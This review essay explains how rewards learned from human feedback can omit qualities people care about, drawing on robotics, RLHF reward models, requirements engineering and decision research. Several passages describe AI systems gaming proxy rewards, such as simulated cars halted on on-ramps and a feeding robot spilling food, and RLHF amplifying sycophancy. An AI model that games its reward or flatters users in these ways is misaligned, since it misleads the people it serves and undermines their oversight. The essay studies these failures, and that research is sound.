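# Discovering reward features that designers did not anticipate from human feedback

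## What does it mean for a reward to be missing a feature?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains AI systems on people's judgments of what the systems do. A designer who cannot write down exactly what makes a good answer, or a good movement of a robot arm, can still ask people to rate examples, choose between them or correct them. An algorithm then works out a scoring rule, called the *reward*, that fits those judgments, and further training pushes the system toward whatever scores highly. The qualities that a reward can count are its *features*, such as the accuracy of an answer or the distance between a cup and a laptop. Human feedback shows how much people care about each feature, but it is a poor guide to qualities that the designers never included. Researchers in robotics, language-model training and software engineering have all looked for ways to find these *missing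 features*.

### How feedback sets the weights

Robotics offers the simplest version of a reward. Losey, Bajcsy and colleagues (2021), in *Physical Interaction as Communication*, describe a robot arm that carries a mug of coffee from a cabinet down to a table while a person sits nearby. They write the reward for the task as θ · φ, where φ is a list of feature values between 0 and 1 and θ is a list of weights, one per feature. Multiply each value by its weight, add up the results, and that is the score. (Their full formula also subtracts a penalty for the effort a person spends on pushing the robot.)

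Suppose the list has three features, with weights of 5, 1 and 3: how upright the cup stays, how close it stays to the table, and how far it stays from an open laptop. A direct path over the keyboard might have values of 1, 0.8 and 0, for a score of 5.8. A detour with values of 1, 0.6 and 0.9 scores 8.3, so the robot takes the detour. If the laptop weight were only 0.1, the detour would score 5.69, and the robot would carry the coffee over the keyboard instead.

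The person knows roughly what the weights should be and the robot does not, so an algorithm has to infer them. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, treat almost every kind of feedback as a choice from a set of options, which is evidence that the chosen option has about the highest reward in the set. Their example is a small grid world with a rug, where the reward has three weights, for staying off the rug, keeping it clean and reaching a goal.

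- In a comparison, the person sees two paths and picks one. If both reach the goal and only one crosses the rug, picking the other cuts away the half of the possible weightings in which walking on the rug is good. It gives no information about the goal.
- In a demonstration, the person shows the whole path, which amounts to a choice among all possible paths. It rules out more: weightings in which reaching the goal is bad go too, and so do those that favor a dirty rug.
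- In a correction, the person nudges the robot off its path. The result resembles the demonstration, except that every nudged path still ends at the goal, so the goal weight stays open.
- In a rating of the plainest sort, approval means that the path was at least as good as the person expected, and disapproval means the opposite.

To learn from a physical correction, the algorithm compares the feature values of the pushed path with those of the planned path and moves the weights in the direction of the difference (Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues, 2022, *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features*). For example, a push that takes the cup further from the laptop raises the laptop weight. All of these methods search for weights on a set of features that somebody fixed before any feedback arrived.

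### From robots to language models

Chatbot developers use the same idea at a larger scale. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (RLHF), divides the basic procedure into three steps. Developers first train a language model that can follow a user's questions. They then collect *preference data*, which records which of two answers a person chose, and fit a *reward model* to this data. Finally, the language model produces answers, the reward model scores them, and an optimizer adjusts the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely. RLHF is now one of several training stages, alongside fine-tuning on example answers and reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable results. Lambert describes RLHF as the stage that handles the style of language and subtle preferences that are hard to quantify.

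The usual way to fit a reward model is with the Bradley–Terry model, which gives the probability that a person prefers answer *a* to answer *b* as e^r(a) / (e^r(a) + e^r(b)), where r(a) and r(b) are the answers' scores. This probability depends only on the gap between the scores. The model predicts that people will pick the higher-scoring answer about 73% of the time when the gap is 1 and about 95% of the time when it is 3. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, describes reward-model training as logistic regression on reward differences. *RRC* (2026) distinguishes discriminative reward models, which output a number, from generative ones, which write out a judgment in words.

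A neural reward model has no hand-written list of features. It reads the whole answer and could, in principle, pick up on any quality in it, but what it learns depends on its training data. The fitted score reflects whatever aspects of the answers the raters were using on the examples they saw, and *From Approximation to Emergence* notes that the data leave the score underdetermined outside those examples. Bobu and colleagues make the same point with the coffee example. One demonstration of a cup going around a laptop could teach a network that the person cares about laptops, cares about upright cups, or simply likes curved paths. Large and varied data can separate these explanations, but someone has to think to collect them. A missing feature in a robot with a hand-written list is therefore an absent entry, while the nearest equivalent in a neural reward model is a quality that the network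 could have represented but that nothing in its inputs or training examples taught it to.

### Four faults that look alike

A robot may carry coffee over a laptop for any of four reasons, and its behavior looks the same in each case.

The reward may include a feature but give it the wrong weight. If distance from the laptop counts for too little, the robot passes too close to the laptop in order to keep the cup near the table. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, call this *misweighting*: the reward in use and the true reward include the same things people want and differ only in how much weight they give each one. More corrections of the ordinary kind will fix it.

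Designers may measure the feature badly. For example, they might code "distance from the laptop" as the straight line from cup to keyboard, when they should use horizontal distance. A cup half a meter directly above the keys would then score the same as a cup half a meter to the side, though only the first can ruin the laptop. Pan and colleagues call such cases *ontological* errors. Their clearest example is a simulated highway where the reward used average speed in place of commute time. A large enough model learned to stop its cars on the on-ramp, which kept traffic on the main road fast but left the passengers in those cars stuck. A related error, which they call *scope*, is measuring the right thing in too few places, as when a city monitors speed only on highways and pushes congestion onto local streets.

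People may also disagree. One flatmate owns the laptop and wants the detour, while the other wants the coffee quickly and has said so just as often. No single set of weights suits both, even though the reward includes all the relevant features and measures them well. Standard reward-model training treats such conflicts as random error, but Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) found in *Diverging Preferences* that most disagreements in the preference data they examined came from factors such as underspecified tasks or differing tastes in response style.

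The remaining possibility is that the feature is missing. The list contains only uprightness and nearness to the table. The owner can push the arm aside every morning, and the algorithm will keep adjusting those two weights, neither of which has anything to do with laptops. *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020) explains that even a method that carefully tracks its own uncertainty estimates which of its hypotheses is correct without checking whether any of them is. Roboticists now create this situation deliberately. For *Unified Learning from Demonstrations, Corrections, and Preferences during Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (2022), experimenters used simulated people to teach a real arm to stay near a table, avoid the space above a laptop and keep a cup upright. They varied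 whether the robot had all the features, lacked the one that mattered or started with none.

These faults are harder to tell apart than the laptop example suggests. In one of Pan and colleagues' simulations, a program sets social-distancing rules during an epidemic, and its reward counts infections and the severity of the rules but not political cost. The larger models imposed restrictions early, when the public could see no reason for them, and kept both hospital use and average restrictions low. Pan and colleagues classify this as ontological error, along with the highway example. By the definition used here it is a missing feature, because the reward contained no measure of political cost, not even a poor one. The distinction affects how the reward can be repaired. An engineer with a poor measure of commute time already knows to look for a better one, but somebody has to think of political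 cost before anyone can measure it.

Disagreement in people's feedback can also reflect a missing feature. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use the term *hidden context* for anything that influences people's feedback but isn't an input to the reward model. In their example, most users of a college-admissions chatbot are well off and prefer answers without information on the Pell Grant, an American aid program for low-income students, so training removes it. The missing feature is the student's income, which helps explain why users disagree. If 80% of users are well off and lose 1 point of usefulness when the grant is mentioned, while the other 20% gain 10, including the information gives an average gain of 1.2 points, but it loses four out of five pairwise choices. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that standard preference learning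 ranks answers by how often they win such choices, averaged over the alternatives, so it ignores how much more the minority needs the information.

### The same problem in software

Software engineers faced this problem decades before anyone trained a reward model. *Requirements engineering* is the discipline of finding out, modeling, communicating and documenting what a system must do or be. A *requirement* is to a software project what a feature is to a reward, and when nobody writes a requirement down, the result tends to be a program that works but does not help. Finding requirements, by consulting documents and by talking to or watching the people concerned, is called *elicitation*. The discipline has a large and mature literature, but the problem persists because, as Sporsem, Hatling and colleagues note in *Knowns and Unknowns*, the people who develop a system are usually not the people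 who will use it. Expert users know a great deal that developers do not, and much of it cannot be put into words, as the philosopher Michael Polanyi argued.

Requirements researchers sort this knowledge by who holds it and who is aware of it. They take their terms from a 2002 press briefing in which Donald Rumsfeld, then US Secretary of Defense, spoke of known knowns, known unknowns and unknown unknowns, and they add a fourth category, unknown knowns. Sporsem and colleagues applied the scheme at DNV, a company that inspects and certifies ships, while it was replacing the software its surveyors use.

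| Class | Who has the knowledge | At DNV | With the coffee robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known known | Users and developers | Surveyors wanted the new system to resemble the old one, and developers knew it | The owner asked for an upright cup, and it is on the list |
| Known unknown | Developers know there is a gap | Developers realized they lacked knowledge of the surveyors' work | The designers have yet to ask how near the table the cup should travel |
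| Unknown known | Users only | Surveyors talk problems over by phone and ignore the chat function built for that | The owner never carries drinks over electronics and has never mentioned it |
| Unknown unknown | Neither side is aware of a gap | Surveyors described a simpler, more orderly job than the one they do | The hot cup is marking the varnish of a shelf, and nobody has noticed |

The last class includes two different cases. The surveyors in a sense had the missing knowledge, because they adapted their inspections to each ship every working day, but they left it out when they described the job. An observer could learn it by following a surveyor around. Nobody knows about the varnish, so an observer would have nobody to follow.

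### Why needs stay unspoken

People keep relevant knowledge to themselves for several reasons, which call for different remedies. Sutcliffe, Sawyer and colleagues (2018), in *Known and unknown requirements in healthcare*, mention that people may withhold it deliberately for personal reasons. An expert may also not realize that the knowledge is useful to the person asking, may never hear the right question, or may be able to use the knowledge but not easily express it. Sporsem and colleagues add that users may not realize they have the knowledge, and suspect that most withholding is unintentional. The laptop owner might be embarrassed about the last spill, think the point is too obvious to mention, be unable to say how close is too close, or be unaware of the habit. *Tacit need* is a convenient name for the unintentional cases.

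In *Ambiguity and Tacit Knowledge in Requirements Elicitation Interviews*, Ferrari, Spoletini and Gnesi give a rough indication of how much of what goes unsaid is known to somebody. One analyst conducted 34 simulated interviews with people who had an idea for a software product, and the researchers examined the 232 remarks that the analyst had found ambiguous. Clearing up the ambiguity usually brought out something the customer knew but had not said. This happened in about 75% of cases when the customers were software engineers and 84% when they were experts in other fields. Unknown unknowns made up 16% and 12% respectively. The researchers judged the cases themselves and present the figures as informative only. The count also covers only what an ambiguous remark happened to expose, so it misses any need that nobody came near to mentioning.

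One of their examples shows how an unknown unknown can surface. A physician wanted a program to help general practitioners with skin conditions because they were sending too many patients to dermatologists. Later he complained that the practitioners were prescribing the wrong drugs. The analyst pointed out that these were different problems. After hesitating for ten seconds, the physician decided that the main objective was instead to help practitioners recognize when a condition might be severe. He seems to have arrived at this goal during the conversation rather than to have been hiding it.

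Sutcliffe and colleagues ran into a harder case. They wanted to detect early signs of dementia from the way people use a computer, and planned to ask clinicians and neuroscientists which changes in typing, mouse use and e-mail would be diagnostic. At the outset the team saw no obvious unknown unknowns. But no mature diagnostic model of this kind existed, and the experts also lacked much of the knowledge the team had come for. Neither side had anticipated how much healthy individuals differ from one another, which became a problem during the project. Better interviewing would not have helped much, and Sutcliffe and colleagues recommend repeated prototypes and tests instead. In *Requirements elicitation*, an earlier review of the field, Sutcliffe and Sawyer (2013) had called unknown unknowns the most difficult question, and in the slides for their talk they conceded that there was no "silver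 bullet" for them.

### Reweighting and adding

A requirements analyst who learns of a new need adds it to the list of requirements. A standard reward-learning algorithm has no step for adding features. When the owner pushes the arm away from the laptop, the algorithm only changes how much the existing features count, which is called *reweighting*.

Bobu and colleagues describe a method that uses the other kind of feedback in their 2022 paper. The algorithm first estimates how well the existing features explain the push. If they explain it badly, the robot prompts the person to place the arm above the laptop and lead it away several times, in several directions. A neural network learns from these movements what "away from the laptop" means. The new feature starts with a weight of zero, and the algorithm then uses the original push to set the weight. Repeating the push could never have supplied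 the feature. A person who compares two chatbot answers is in much the same position. Choosing the second answer shifts the weights, but if the person also remarks that the first was condescending, somebody could add that quality as a feature.

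## Why do more ratings not supply a missing feature?

When a reward leaves out a quality that people care about, their ratings still reflect it. The fitting procedure attributes as much of that quality's influence as possible to the listed features and treats the rest as noise. This can put the wrong weight on a feature that the designers may have measured accurately, and more ratings make the estimate of that weight more precise without correcting it.

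### How a listed feature absorbs a missing one

Suppose that people's true reward for an answer is w_K·φ_K + w_M·φ_M, where φ_K is a known feature, φ_M is a missing one, and w_K and w_M are their weights. The algorithm has only φ_K to work with. It fits the ratings by least squares, which means choosing the weight that makes the squared prediction errors as small as possible. That weight equals the covariance of the ratings with φ_K, divided by the variance of φ_K. Putting the true reward in place of the ratings gives

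learned weight = w_K + w_M·d

where d is the slope of φ_M on φ_K, or how much the missing feature rises in the data, on average, when the known one rises by one unit. Statisticians call the extra term omitted-variable bias. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025), in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, warn that reward learning will suffer from it whenever a factor behind people's choices goes unmeasured.

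Suppose people like helpful detail in a chatbot's answers, *h*, and dislike flattery, *s*, twice as strongly, so that rating = h − 2s. The designers included detail as a feature but did not think of flattery. In the rated answers, flattery rises by 0.3 for every unit of detail, perhaps because longer answers tend to open with praise for the question. The reward model learns a weight on detail of 1 − 2 × 0.3 = 0.4 instead of the correct value of 1.

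The number of ratings does not appear in the formula and affects only the margin of error. If detail has a standard deviation of 1, and the part of flattery that detail does not predict has a standard deviation of 0.5, the 95% confidence interval for the weight is about 0.2 to 0.6 with a hundred ratings and 0.38 to 0.42 with ten thousand. *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics* (2026) contains a similar result for comparisons, though its features are distorted rather than absent. Its error bound has one term that shrinks with the square root of the number of comparisons and another, caused by the distortion, that does not shrink.

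For answers like the ones people rated, 0.4 is a good prediction. Each extra unit of detail comes with 0.3 units of flattery, and the rating rises by 0.4 on average, so a test on held-back ratings would show nothing wrong. The prediction can fail once training changes the answers. Suppose the easiest kind of detail to add is specific praise for the user's own draft, and flattery now rises by 0.8 per unit of detail. The learned reward still rises by 0.4 per unit, but the true rating changes by 1 − 2 × 0.8 = −0.6.

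The slope does not have to change like this. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, prove that training against a reward makes a behavior more common exactly when the behavior is positively correlated with an exponential function of the reward among the starting model's answers. So flattery will increase along with detail, even though flattery is not part of the reward. But if the two follow a joint normal distribution, the same formula keeps the slope at 0.3, and training still does some good. For the slope to reach 0.8, the highest-scoring answers must be more flattering than the overall trend predicts. This can happen because stronger optimization puts more weight on the extremes, where Shapira and colleagues show that a few rare answers can reverse the overall effect.

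*Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Tien, He and colleagues, 2022) tests how much damage a missing feature can do, using a simulated robot that feeds a person from a spoon. The researchers generated preferences from a known true reward and trained a reward model on them. When the model could observe everything that the preferences depended on, the resulting robot succeeded 97% of the time. When they hid the food from the model, success fell to 4%. The model had put too much weight on features it could still observe, including the distance from spoon to mouth, so the robot brought the spoon to the mouth and spilled the food. The robot didn't need to see the food to do the task, since one trained on the true reward with the same restricted view succeeded 99% of the time.

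### The trace in the data

A missing feature does leave evidence behind. Take two answers with equal detail, one of them more flattering by one unit. The learned reward gives both the same score and so predicts that people will choose each half the time. Their true rewards differ by 2, and people who follow the Bradley–Terry rule will pick the less flattering answer with probability 1/(1 + e^−2), or 88%. A standard algorithm puts the mismatch down to noise. (With comparisons, the formula for the learned weight is only approximate, because this apparent noise also pulls the weights toward zero.)

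More ratings can make a pattern like this easier to see, and some learning systems now check for feedback that their features fail to explain. But the pattern doesn't identify the missing feature, because the less flattering answers might also be shorter or cooler in tone. Bobu and colleagues (2020) add that a system with a richer set of possible rewards is more likely to find one that fits the feedback fairly well, and so to treat a missing feature as slight noise. It may take much more feedback before no candidate fits.

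### When an incomplete reward is bound to do harm

The harm in the flattery example depended on an assumed slope. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) looked for conditions under which harm is guaranteed. In their model, a person cares about L attributes of the world and always prefers more of each, but a robot is rewarded for only J of them, where J is less than L. Resources are limited, so raising one attribute eventually means lowering another, and each attribute has a floor. The robot keeps raising its score toward the maximum possible.

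If this process settles on a final state, every unlisted attribute ends up at its floor. If one were still above its floor, the robot could reduce it slightly, use the freed resources to increase a listed attribute and get a higher score, so the process would not have settled.

Their example is a system that recommends content online. The designer cares equally about ad revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, and the squares of the four values can add up to at most 100. The reward counts only the first two. The numbers below assume a convenient starting point and that no value can fall below zero.

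| | Revenue | Engagement | Diversity | Well-being | Reward | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Partway | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| End | 7.1 | 7.1 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

The early gains are real because revenue and engagement started out very low. After the midpoint, the loss of diversity and well-being outweighs each further gain.

The floor of zero limits the loss here. The main theorem concerns unlimited losses and requires two conditions. First, moving the world far enough in any direction must make it either impossible or undesirable. (Formally, for every utility level *u*, the set of feasible states with utility of at least *u* must be compact.) Diminishing returns can satisfy this condition, since extra revenue is worth less and less but still uses up resources. Second, at least one unlisted attribute must have a low enough floor.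 Under these conditions, optimizing any fixed incomplete reward eventually pushes utility below any given level.

The simplest way to avoid this problem is to stop optimizing early, as in the middle row of the table. RLHF usually includes a penalty for moving away from the starting model, so it does not reach the limit that the theorem describes. The theorem is therefore a better guide to the direction in which optimization pushes a real chatbot than to how far the chatbot will go. The model also assumes that every attribute competes for resources, so it does not cover an unlisted quality that takes no resources to maintain.

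Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell analyze two other ways to avoid this problem. If the robot can hold every unlisted attribute constant, any gain in the reward is a gain in utility, but they concede that it is hard to make a robot avoid affecting a large and unknown set of things. The person can instead keep revising the reward, but in the worst case this also fails, because the robot might sacrifice a huge amount of diversity for a tiny gain in revenue before anyone can react. They therefore assume that the robot wastes nothing and changes the world slowly. The person can then list the J attributes that matter most at the moment, let the robot work for a while and choose again. Utility rises with each round until the most important attributes matter about equally.

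This last result supports revising rewards often, but it assumes much of the knowledge that a designer with a missing feature lacks. The person in the model knows all L attributes and can tell which matter most at any time, and is limited only because the reward has room for J of them. Someone who has never thought about content diversity would not know to add it to the reward when it starts to fall.

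### Uncertainty about the weights

A more cautious system could treat its reward as uncertain. Designers write a reward with particular situations in mind, so *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) treats the written reward as evidence about the true one. The method assumes that the probability of a designer choosing a given set of weights is proportional to e^(βV), where V is the true value of the behavior those weights produce in the training environment and β measures the designer's skill. Bayes' rule then gives a probability distribution over the true weights.

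"Inverse Reward Design" tests its method in a grid world called Lavaland, where a robot crosses dirt and grass to reach a target. The designer's map contains no lava. Any weight on lava would lead to the same behavior on that map, so the written reward gives no information about lava, and the distribution over its weight stays wide. When the robot meets lava on a new map, it plans for the worst weights in a sample from the distribution and usually goes around. A harder version has no feature for lava, but each type of terrain produces its own pattern across 50 readings. The robot still largely avoids lava when its reward uses those readings directly, but it does worse when the reward uses the output of a classifier built to recognize only dirt, grass and targets.

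Flattery is different. Two answers with equal detail have the same feature value, so they get the same score under every possible weight. However wide the distribution is, the method treats the answers as equally good with no uncertainty, so planning for the worst case can't separate them either. Lava was never missing in this sense, because it either had its own feature or showed up in the readings. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that the method works only if the rewards under consideration include the true one or something close to it. They suspect that it would fail in Lavaland if the robot received terrain types as red, green and blue color values, because a weighted sum of the three is unlikely to match what people want.

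Recent work on asking people better questions also requires a set of candidate features to begin with. *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026) describes a robot that identifies which of these features its earlier lessons left unclear and directs people's attention to them.

### Do neural reward models escape the problem?

Neural reward models have no list of features, so they partly avoid the problem when a quality, such as flattery, is present in the words of an answer. If the rated answers vary in flattery and people react to it consistently, a network can learn from ordinary comparisons to penalize it, even if no one thought of it, and more comparisons will improve that learning. But the network still cannot learn about a quality that the text does not contain, such as the incomes of the students who asked about college admissions. Even when the quality is in the text, the network can fail to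 learn it from the ratings for several reasons.

One reason is that the answers being compared may not differ in the missing feature. If both are equally flattering, flattery cancels out of the difference between their scores, and any weight on it fits the rater's choice equally well. Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) found this problem on a large scale in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*. They surveyed 15,000 people in five countries, and the values people preferred in chatbot answers varied much more than those reflected in the answers of the 21 language models they tested. When they sampled four answers from a model in the usual way, at least one reflected traditional values only 15% of the time, and at least one put economic and physical security first only 30% of the time. Standard training methods could not learn a preference for such answers from data like this.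 *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) also reports that language models give similar answers to open-ended questions.

Zhang and colleagues propose a simple remedy: they asked one model to write four answers together that represent diverse values, which raised the two figures to 60% and 53%. Because the prompt did not specify which values to include, this approach might also reveal differences that nobody had in mind. But the prompt did specify that the answers should differ in values, and such answers would not necessarily differ in flattery.

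Even when the answers do differ, a choice does not show which difference decided it. Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, point out that a comparison reduces all the criteria to one verdict. Someone who prefers a short, plain answer to a long, flattering one may dislike flattery or may be in a hurry. Telling the two apart takes varied examples, as with the cup's detour around the laptop. A choice also doesn't show how close the decision was. *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons* (2026) notes that forced choices record a clear judgment and a conflicted one identically.

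People may also overlook the quality or give it little weight when choosing. In *Preferred, Not Safer* (2026), clinicians chose between pairs of answers and also scored both answers on separate criteria. The researchers could then look for choices that went against the same clinician's scores, and they conclude that such choices are a poor proxy for clinical safety. This problem can be harder to detect than the one in the earlier flattery example. If people enjoy flattery while rating and regret it later, the reward model predicts their choices correctly, so the 88% pattern never appears and further ratings match its predictions. Shapira and colleagues trace a related failure in chatbots that agree with users' false beliefs. Where raters favor agreement, the reward model learns to reward it.

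When two qualities are correlated, more ratings can help separate their effects as long as the correlation is not perfect, but many more may be needed. In a linear model that includes both features, a correlation of 0.9 multiplies the number of ratings needed for a given precision by about five. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar studied correlated qualities using a public dataset in which answers have scores for truthfulness and for following instructions. They generated choices from a reward that gave these qualities weights of one quarter and three quarters, then trained reward models on the text without showing them the scores. When the two qualities had a correlation of 0.6 in the training data, the models predicted 67.8% of choices correctly on new examples with the same correlation, but only 59.7% on new examples where the correlation was negative. The correlation in the full dataset is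 0.63.

High accuracy on test comparisons does not rule these problems out. Tien and colleagues trained neural reward models on 52,326 comparisons for three simulated robot tasks and gave them all the information the true reward depended on. The models got more than 92% of test comparisons right in every task, but a robot trained on the learned reward to scratch an itch succeeded in about 1% of attempts, compared with 97% for one trained on the true reward. More data and a larger network did not solve the problem. Performance improved sharply when the researchers added a feature indicating whether the robot had scratched the itch. The network's original inputs already contained the information needed to compute that feature, but it had not learned to do so. Naming a feature can therefore help even when a model could in principle find it unaided.

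Where the ratings leave a question open, a reward model's preference can come from the language model it was built on. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) studied reward models built on two families of language models, Llama and Gemma. When scoring one-word answers to a question about the greatest thing ever, a Llama-based model scored variations of "freedom" highest, while a Gemma-based model scored variations of "love" highest. The same developer had trained both on the same preference data. The researchers found similar differences in the original language models before any preference training, and the differences persisted when they varied the source and amount of preference data.

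Correcting the weight on one known quality can even worsen another that nobody is monitoring. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) added a length penalty to the reward for a small language model, since reward models often favor long answers. The answers became shorter, but they also became overconfident and less accurate on open-ended factual questions. Training without the penalty caused neither the overconfidence nor the loss of accuracy. They prove that no score computed only on a fixed set of test answers can distinguish a successful correction from one that has shifted the problem to another quality, even with access to the true reward. Checking several qualities at once in the newly trained model's own answers can distinguish them, but in this case only if someone has thought to check confidence.

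## Can people list what they care about when asked?

Designers could ask people which qualities matter to them and add the answers to the reward, instead of collecting more ratings. This works only if people can list those qualities. Decision researchers have tested whether they can. They use the word *objective* for anything a person wants from a choice, such as a low price or a short commute. An objective plays the same role in a decision as a feature does in a reward.

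### Half the list is missing

Bond, Carlson and Keeney (2008), in *Generating Objectives*, began by asking business students who had recently chosen an MBA program to imagine that they had not yet picked a school and to write down every objective relevant to the choice. The students then read a master list of 28 possible objectives, such as geographic location and the availability of electives, and ticked those that mattered to them personally. Next they marked each ticked objective that matched something they had written. The ticked objectives left unmarked were those the student cared about but had not thought of. Finally, the students ranked their ten most important objectives.

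Sixty-two students completed the task correctly. On average, they wrote down 7.4 objectives themselves and ticked 13.6 on a list they were shown. Only 6.0 of the ticked objectives matched ones they had written down, so they recognized the other 7.6 only when they saw them. Many of these were important. One student in ten had not written down the objective they ranked first, and 71% had left out at least one of their top five.

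Two further studies gave similar results, one with students in a weekend executive program and the other with students who were interviewing for summer internships.

| | Full-time MBA | Executive MBA | Internship |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usable participants | 62 | 70 | 28 |
| Objectives on the master list | 28 | 31 | 29 |
| Ticked as relevant | 13.6 | 14.3 | 14.8 |
| Matched the student's own list | 6.0 | 6.6 | 6.8 |
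| Recognized only on the master list | 7.6 | 7.7 | 7.9 |

The internship students had the best chance of producing a full list, with a week to think, a reminder partway through and encouragement to consult other people, but they still missed about half. They were also generous when matching items between the lists. One student matched a wish for multicultural coworkers to the chance to meet senior managers. Bond and colleagues therefore think the figures overstate how complete the students' own lists were.

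Some students may have left things off their own lists because they were lazy and rushed. If so, those who wrote the least should have recognized the most on the master list, but Bond and colleagues found no such pattern in the first study. This check is fairly weak, because students who care about more things would both write more and tick more, which could hide the effect of rushing.

The researchers drew up the master list by brainstorming and talking to earlier students, but it too was incomplete. Several participants wrote in school rankings, alumni support and diversity, which the researchers added for the second study. The method cannot count an omission if neither the student nor the researchers thought of the objective.

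Bond and colleagues also describe a company case. Keeney interviewed 12 executives at Seagate Software, a new company that the disk-drive maker Seagate was forming from about a dozen acquired firms. He spoke to each for about an hour, raised neglected topics such as customers and society, and later invited them to correct a written list. Together the executives named 39 specific objectives, but the average executive named only 14, or 36%. Only one mentioned an objective about society at large. The group later agreed that the combined list represented what the company wanted. This is weaker evidence than the student studies, because the executives did not tick the objectives individually, and a manager may accept a colleague's objective in a meeting without personally caring about it.

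### Did the master list put ideas into people's heads?

A student who had never thought about alumni support might tick it because it sounds sensible. The master list would then be creating objectives rather than revealing them. Bond and colleagues think it unlikely that students ticked extra items to look thorough, because their answers were anonymous. The students also left about half of each master list unticked.

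The researchers also tested whether the recognized objectives still mattered to the executive students about a week after they chose them, when they were less likely to remember which ones they had thought of themselves. The students ranked their ten most important objectives. On average, the recognized objectives ranked almost as high (5.8) as those on the students' own lists (5.1). This time 35% of students had left the objective they ranked first off their own lists.

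The internship students rated their objectives from 1 to 9 about five days after ticking them. They gave an average of 7.4 to objectives from their own lists and 6.8 to those they had only recognized. The researchers added two items for comparison. A bogus objective, the chance to mentor other employees, scored 2.9. It was not on the master list, and no student had mentioned it. Better communication skills, a reasonable objective that only five students had ticked, scored 4.7. *Improving the Generation of Decision Objectives* (Bond, Carlson and Keeney, 2010) cites these low scores as support for the listing method.

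The bogus item shows that students did not rate everything on the page as important. It is weaker evidence about the ticking, because it was not on the master list, so nobody could tick it. Putting several bogus objectives on the master list and counting the ticks would have tested the objection more directly. Students may also have rated an objective highly to stay consistent with having ticked it. Still, if they had ticked objectives merely out of politeness, they would probably not have rated them nearly as high as the ones they came up with themselves.

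None of these studies shows that missing an objective leads to a worse choice, as Bond and colleagues acknowledge. But they warn that a model of someone's choices will often have omitted-variable bias if it includes only the factors the person reports. A reward that designers build from people's own lists would have the same fault as the reward that left out flattery.

### Which prompts help?

Bond and colleagues (2010) consider two reasons why people miss objectives. A person may think too narrowly, staying within one or two kinds of objective, or too shallowly, stopping before they have covered even those. In a preliminary survey, students listed what they wanted in a poster for their room, saw a list of 36 possibilities and explained their omissions. Of the 78 usable explanations, 49% described narrow thinking and 36% described shallow thinking. Only 6% of students said that they could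 not put their objectives into words.

The researchers then sorted the objectives from the 2008 studies into four categories per study. In the first study, students wrote an average of 2.6 objectives in their fullest category, compared with an expected 1.8 if categories made no difference. In their emptiest category they wrote 0.6, compared with an expected 1.4. This fits with narrow thinking, but chance would produce part of the gap, because even if people recalled objectives at random, one category would end up fuller than expected and another emptier.

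Three experiments tested ways to help people list more of their objectives. In the first, 20 doctoral students listed an average of 7.25 objectives for choosing a dissertation topic. They then tried again with headings such as "personal objectives after graduating" and added an average of 4.5 more. Because every student got both the headings and a second try, the experiment could not show which had helped.

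The second experiment gave 158 MBA students only one try at listing their objectives. Some got a blank page, some got category headings and some got four sample objectives. Students with headings wrote longer lists, averaging 12.7 objectives compared with 9.2 on the blank page. But when they saw the master list, students in both groups recognized an average of 7.9 objectives they had missed. Bond and colleagues conclude that the headings made the lists more specific but no more complete.

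Seeing sample objectives seemed to make students miss more objectives of their own. Students who saw them later recognized 10.8 missed objectives on average, and their own lists were not reliably longer after adjusting for the four samples. Memory researchers have similarly found that seeing part of a list makes the rest harder to recall. Three of the four samples concerned reputation or ranking, so a more varied set might do less harm. A designer who asks raters for missing qualities and offers "accuracy" and "clarity" as examples risks getting more answers of the same kind.

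The third experiment tested whether encouragement helps people list more objectives. The 295 students listed an average of 6.4 objectives for choosing an internship and then received one of six prompts. Five included a warning that people typically list fewer than half of their significant objectives at first, that the missing ones are just as important, and that most people can find more if they try.

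| Prompt | Average number added | Students who added any |
|---|---|---|
| Review your list, with no warning | 0.55 | 20% |
| Warning | 2.77 | 88% |
| Warning, add at least three | 3.08 | 87% |
| Warning, add at least six | 3.90 | 94% |
| Warning, add at least nine | 4.87 | 87% |
| Warning and category headings | 3.56 | 81% |

The warning accounted for most of the increase in the number of objectives students listed. Higher targets also produced more objectives, while adding headings to the warning had no reliable effect. Students rated the added objectives about as highly as their original ones (7.2 and 7.3 out of 9). Bond and colleagues do not report how many objectives students still missed in this experiment, and the second experiment had shown that students can list more objectives and still leave out just as many.

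Bond and colleagues recommend that people first list their objectives alone, then try to double the list, and only then consult someone else's. In a group, each member should write and extend a list alone before any discussion, because hearing other people's objectives can draw members away from their own ideas. The group can then merge the lists and add any new objectives that come up in discussion. Interviews by analysts or language models can also prompt people who have run out of answers.

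### Can people explain their choices?

Designers might instead ask why somebody preferred one answer to another. *Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) is the classic case against trusting such explanations. In one of its studies, 52 shoppers examined four identical pairs of nylon stockings laid out in a row, said which was the best quality and explained why. Shoppers chose the rightmost pair almost four times as often as the leftmost, but nobody mentioned position, and almost everyone denied that it had influenced them.

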